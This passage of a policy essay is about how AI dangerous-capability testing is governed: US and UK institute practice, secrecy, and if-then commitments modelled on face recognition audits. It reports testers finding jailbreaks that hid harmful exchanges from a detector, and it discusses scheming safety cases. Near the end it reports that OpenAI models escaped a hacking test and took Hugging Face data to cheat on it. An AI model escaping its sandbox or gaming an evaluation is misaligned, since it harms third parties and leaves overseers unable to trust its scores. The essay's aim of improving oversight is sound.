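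CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

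Control of the testing centre was also shifting. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If that is right, the White House was helping to run the centre well before the June pause. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is consistent with the October report.

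Some critics fear that political staff will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. According to the ABC News report, others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That hope is reasonable for an office with such a small budget. But more influence and money would do little for outsiders, who can judge whether the findings are honest only if somebody publishes them.

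### Should the results be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of hacking tests. A good test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. Companies may also be more willing to lend the government an unreleased model if nobody will publish its weaknesses, and the order provides for confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property.

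Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this but still asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish. In his letter, he argues that public findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Five Democratic senators later asked the White House what standards it used to assess models and what had justified the controls on Anthropic.

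The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is there to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra check would take some time.

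That proposal addresses the worry about errors without revealing secrets, but it leaves customers and other governments uninformed. Publishing each model's overall result while keeping the questions secret would help them more. NIST has done this for years in face recognition, publishing scores and withholding the photographs. The comparison is imperfect because a high score for hacking can tell criminals which model to use, but that objection is weak once a model is on sale, because its developer will be advertising the same ability.

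### Published tests of Chinese models

The Associated Press overstated the pause in CAISI's publishing when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, dated five weeks after the executive order, and a later item on its successor, GLM-5.3, so the pause evidently did not extend to Chinese models. The list also has draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user, which is open for comment until February 2027.

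CAISI's evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones and examine their security. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost and security, and that their censorship might pose risks to users. Two months later, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

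GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall and like Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, at hacking. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed. The hacking result is arguably more worrying than the findings about DeepSeek, because it was close to those of the leading models.

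The best-known bans on Chinese AI came before any of these tests. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in January and February 2025, and Australia did the same for its federal government. They cited data security and the Chinese state's influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so political concern led to the tests.

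In December 2025, after the first evaluation, Congress passed a defence policy law that requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems. The evaluation could have influenced the law, but probably not by much, because members of Congress had been proposing bans on DeepSeek since February. No ban is known to be based on the later evaluations of Kimi or GLM.

Procurement may be a better way to give test results consequences. According to NIST's list, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate AI products when federal agencies buy them. If the GSA refused products that failed, CAISI's results would have a direct consequence, which they now lack. But as NIST describes it, the agreement covers only support for evaluation and doesn't require products to pass.

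### What Britain's testers have changed

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Like CAISI, it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, but it has more money and has kept publishing. Shortly before the White House meeting in August 2026, it released test results and warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models, according to 高.

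The institute's clearest effect has been on safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI gave its researchers unusual access to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, including versions without the normal refusals. The researchers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the protections against biological misuse. OpenAI said that some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how it enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. That September, Anthropic described a similar case in which government testers had found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its detection system. The company redesigned part of that system instead of just blocking the one technique.

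These are the companies' own accounts, published partly to show that they cooperate with governments. But they are good evidence that the tests made released models harder to misuse, because they describe specific faults and repairs, and admitting the faults did not benefit the companies. They do not show that the institute stopped a release, which it could not have done by itself. Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

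Such repairs depend on early access. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays the report, which cited unnamed sources and traced the request to Cairncross's office. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

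A government has an obvious interest in learning first what its own companies' models can do, and Britain loses little if American tests finish quickly. However, the three models were on sale before the story appeared, and the British institute usually tests models before release. British testers can still examine a public model as any customer can, but they have missed the chance to get faults fixed before millions of people use it. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, cannot easily make up for the missed British tests on an eighth of the budget. The two institutes had previously tested models together before release, so the US request changed their practice as well as delaying British tests, despite what the official said about standing policy.

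### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside testers also depend on a company's employees, who know what the tests might miss. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

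The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which evaluates models for several developers. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

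Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's work may have included contact with METR, and a particular message may still have broken a rule about confidential information. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Even if OpenAI was within its rights, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, and the evaluator may not know what it is missing.

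California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, but only if the staff take the warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. It does not protect staff who take the warning to an independent evaluator such as METR.

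## Which lessons carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations?

The lessons about who makes the decision carry over well. In both fields, a finding has more effect when a particular person or company has agreed on the response beforehand and has to answer for it, and when the people who would lose by acting can't cancel it. The lessons about repair carry over less well, because a false match in face recognition is a fault the supplier can fix, while a dangerous ability is often the skill customers pay for. The closest equivalent to a face recognition audit is a test of a model's safeguards, since weak safeguards are also a fault.

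### Where the two fields are alike

Gender Shades named three companies that could each fix their own product. With AI models, it can be hard to tell whether a test informed any decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's written argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. The reviewers found the company's documents too ambiguous to tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

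Agreeing beforehand how to respond to a finding seems to help in both fields. Detroit's court settlement specified what police could not do with a face recognition match. They used the technology nine times in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The fall began in 2024, the year of the settlement, though publicity about the wrongful arrests may have contributed.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests how specific a trigger could be. An AI developer would have to act if its model gave someone with a college education but no specialist training a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon in six months with about $50,000. In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credited Anthropic's written policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with such weapons. He wrote that the work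 needed many teams with other priorities, and a public goal got them to cooperate. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but he was just as open about what the policy did badly.

Karnofsky's main complaint about Anthropic's old policy matches what happened with the British police database, where police chiefs reversed a stricter match threshold because it produced fewer leads. At Anthropic, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He was defending a looser policy and had reason to stress the pressure, but the admission also reflects poorly on his employer. The risk may be greater with AI models than with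 the police database. Police accepted the finding and then reversed the remedy, which left a record. A company that fears a pause can instead reach a milder finding, and outsiders may never notice.

### Where the comparison is weaker

British police were searching with version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software when the supplier had already reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the software's bias. If the supplier's claim is true, police could have had fairer software without giving up anything useful, since nobody wants false matches.

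A model's hacking ability is different because defenders need it too. CSIS points to a US government contest in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Removing the ability would make a model less useful to people trying to stop attacks.

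Another difference is whether the harm already has victims. Robert Williams could sue Detroit, but nobody can sue over a biological attack that has not happened. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped work because of such uncertain evidence would seem to be "crying wolf". He wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high nine months after it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025. This argument is strong for biology but weaker for hacking, which already has victims. Bias in face recognition can also be hard to see, since most people whose custody photographs wrongly appear in a search never find out.

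Face recognition auditors have better access than outside testers of AI models, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. The ACLU could test Amazon's product cheaply and without the company's help. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that outside testers mostly examined AI models with the safeguards switched on, perhaps because developers rarely share the unprotected versions. Outsiders can still test the safeguards of any model on sale, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. And outsiders could not have bought access to the British police database, so the bias in the police system stayed secret for over a year. Access depends on whether the product is on the open market, and a model usually isn't when its developer decides whether to release it.

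Finally, a high danger score can be good publicity, as it probably was for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas no supplier boasts about false matches. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's account of pressure to find models harmless, but both can be true if a company's incentive depends on what it must do after its model crosses a threshold. The company may be happy to announce the result if it only has to limit sales to selected partners for a while, but it has a reason to deny the result if it faces a long pause. An outside check is useful in both cases.

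### The police threshold as an if-then commitment

Police chiefs had no agreed rule for responding to the bias finding in September 2024. They could have adopted something like this before the test:

- Trigger: an independent test, at the setting police use, finds that more than 2% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match for any group, defined by race and sex together.
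- Action: within seven days, the National Police Chiefs' Council raises the match threshold for every force to the lowest tested setting that keeps all groups under 2%.
- Who may undo it: an outside body that does not depend on police leads. The higher threshold stays until that body decides.
- Evidence: forces rerun old searches that led to confirmed identifications and count how many the higher threshold would have missed. They also test how often human reviewers reject false matches.
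- Public notice: the Home Office tells the data protection regulator at once, and within 14 days publishes the test result, the old and new settings, and the reasons for any later change.

People could reasonably prefer a number other than 2%, but it also matters that the limit applies to each group's rate of false matches rather than to the ratio between groups. A ratio rule might, for example, allow the worst-affected group at most ten times as many false matches as the least affected. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, that rule would have allowed a threshold of 0.70, at which 72% of searches for absent Black women returned a false match, because the software did badly for every group. It would have ruled out a threshold of 0.85, at which the figure was 1.2%, because some groups had no false matches.

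Testers must also break results down by race and sex together. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives false-match rates at one setting of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The 5.5% is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so the system would have passed a 6% limit applied by race alone, despite the high rate for Black women.

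Under the 2% rule, police using the laboratory's figures would have chosen a threshold of about 0.85, at which the software still found the right person in 97.4% of searches. The laboratory used clear photographs and a small database, so the best setting for real searches could be different. The proposed rule therefore uses evidence from old cases. In 2024 the forces complained about losing leads, but nobody knew how many of the lost matches were correct. Suppose they had rerun 500 solved cases at the stricter setting. Their complaint would have been weak if the software still found the suspect in 450, but if it found only 150, the outside body would have had good reason to relax the setting.

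This caution could lose police some useful search results. If the outside body took three months to decide, forces would run about 75,000 searches in that time. At the rate Scottish police reported, the old threshold would produce around 1,100 useful results from those searches, and the stricter one would lose an unknown share of them. If the stricter threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, as in 2024, it would also spare police about 31,500 sets of possible matches, most of which would not have been useful. To limit the harm, the rule could let a senior officer approve the old threshold for a murder or a kidnapping and record why.

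In 2024 no outside body had clear power to decide. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a body that will take over the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. It could be the outside body the rule calls for if Parliament lets it decide on individual settings and requires police to send it their test results. William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that proper oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research".

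### The same form applied to hacking

A similar commitment for hacking is easy to write. The table applies it to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, using an invented figure of 90 days.

| Part | Commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human guidance | Nearly every later model will also meet it |
| Action | Only vetted defenders may use the model for 90 days, and longer if safeguards are not ready | Other defenders have to wait, and rivals may release similar models |
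| Who may undo it | A body outside the developer | No independent body has both the expertise and the authority |
| Evidence | Outside testers fail to get past the safeguards, and maintainers have fixed most of the serious flaws | Nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented |
| Public notice | The developer announces the result and explains the later release | The announcement advertises the model and tells thieves which one to steal |

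The trigger fails because the ability does not go away. Face recognition software can improve until it falls back under the 2% limit, which ends the restriction. But a developer's next model will probably be better at hacking than the last, so once one model crosses the threshold, later tests will all have the same result. The decision to release then has to depend on something other than the model's ability, such as how good the safeguards are or how many flaws the defenders have fixed.

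Competition also makes restricting a model less effective. A strict match threshold in Britain protects people there even if police elsewhere use a looser one, but restricting a model because of its hacking ability loses most of its value once another company sells a similar model. A Chinese developer nearly matched Mythos within six months. A 90-day restriction might still be worthwhile, because maintainers can fix many flaws in that time, but an indefinite one would probably last longer than it is useful.

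It is also hard to find someone suitable to lift the restriction. The National Security Agency, which judges models' hacking ability for the US government, knows the subject, but it also spies electronically and could itself use a model that can break into computers. Leaving the decision to the developer would create the same conflict of interest that the police chiefs had. Anthropic's policy would not have helped either, since the February 2026 version removed its references to hacking, according to GovAI. The earlier version had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment.

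Running a dangerous-capability evaluation can itself cause harm, a risk that rerunning old police searches doesn't carry. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and took information from Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation therefore harmed another company and produced an unreliable score.

This kind of commitment works better if a failure of the safeguards triggers it. A developer could promise that if outside testers find a general way past the safeguards in under, say, 100 hours of work, it will not release the model until the same testers have tried and failed to get past a repaired version. Like a false-match rate, the time testers need measures a fault that the developer can fix and others can retest. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have had to postpone Fable 5, because British government testers had made progress towards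 a general bypass in a brief test. The number of hours is hard to set, because skilled testers will eventually get past any safeguards and a very high number would block every release.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report two kinds of test for each model. One, run on a version that refuses nothing, shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. The other, run on the version customers get, shows how well the safeguards work.

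They tried a rough form of this on four models. They had no versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then asked 39 more openly dangerous questions and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
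|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would have thought GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, while the last column alone doesn't show that o1 had much more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro and so would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights. These models are old, and 39 questions are too few for precise figures, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is large enough to illustrate the point.

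One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for releasing a model, so it has no reason to test refusals if the model can't do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal results show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. A more serious objection is that a version built to refuse nothing would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept this and call for tighter security around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks commonly require a test of abilities before safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. Many developers may therefore already run the risk of theft, and for them reporting both sets of results would add little danger. They could send sensitive details to a government institute instead of publishing them.

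### Independent decision-makers

Most existing proposals bring in outsiders to check the evidence but leave the decision with the people who already make it. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors, US agencies would still make the final decision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but the trust cannot normally block a release. In one of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, executives make the final decision and also judge whether their own company tested the model in good faith.

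The best argument against giving the decision to an independent body is that it would be too cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster but seldom for the benefits lost through a delay. When tests are ambiguous, as they now often are in biology, it could repeatedly hold back harmless models. Even a 30-day review would use up a third of a three-month lead over a less careful rival.

The police case suggests a compromise. The chiefs raised the threshold quickly on their own, and the failure came when they were also free to lower it. Developers could likewise restrict a model immediately on their own, and need outside consent only to lift a restriction that their own rules require. Most releases would then go ahead without delay. But a developer could still rewrite its own rules to avoid needing consent. As one reader replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company hasn't committed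 to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The consent requirement therefore needs to be binding by law or contract.

### Published reasons for exceptions

When METR first proposed safety policies in 2023, it included an exception for a developer that kept going because its rivals would not stop. The developer had to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

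Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would do much good. He expects that few people would be alarmed without clear proof of danger, and that other companies would learn they could drop a promise without consequences. He may be right about the public, but he also gives evidence that having to explain a change affects people inside a company. After Anthropic published a report on its 2025 safeguards, staff who discussed changing them often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. British police chiefs faced no such requirement when they reversed their threshold.

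This is the least burdensome of the proposals because it delays nothing and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary explanation. It won't stop a company determined to go ahead, but it would let outsiders see how often companies make exceptions and whether their reasons are sound.

### Expiry dates

Virginia's permission for police face recognition ended automatically because legislators had given it an end date. A developer's permission to sell a model could also lapse unless new tests supported it. CSIS recommends a similar approach for government buyers, with regular evaluations and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. Repeated testing makes sense because users find new ways to get more out of a model after its release.

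Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, a company that runs it four times a year has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Withdrawing a model because of a false alarm could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on it. A lapse in permission could instead stop sales to new customers until a second test confirmed or rejected the result. The permission should expire, rather than the restriction, because a company can wait for a restriction to run out.

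People also get used to AI abilities that once alarmed them. To address this, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers honour the thresholds people would have set several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively, and the post argues that models have now done this or come close. But nobody can establish what people would have promised, and people knew less then about which signs were dangerous. It would be more practical to hold companies to the thresholds they published and make them justify each change.

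### Tests of marginal risk

A marginal-risk test measures how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. CSIS recommends this approach, and it prevents one kind of false alarm. If a textbook or an older model gives the same help, restricting the new model inconveniences users without protecting anyone. Anthropic made this argument about the bypass that led to Fable 5's removal from the market.

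Small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the models already on sale, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. The framework that leaves the final decision to executives also counts open-weight models among the tools people already have, so one careless developer that published a dangerous model would lower the marginal risk of every other developer's models. GovAI adds that a company allowed to go ahead only if its marginal risk is small has a reason to argue that it is small.

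A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids the accumulation but brings back the false alarms. Developers could report both figures and use them for different decisions. The risk compared with 2021 shows whether governments need to prepare for a danger, whoever created it, while the marginal risk shows whether holding back one company's model would help.
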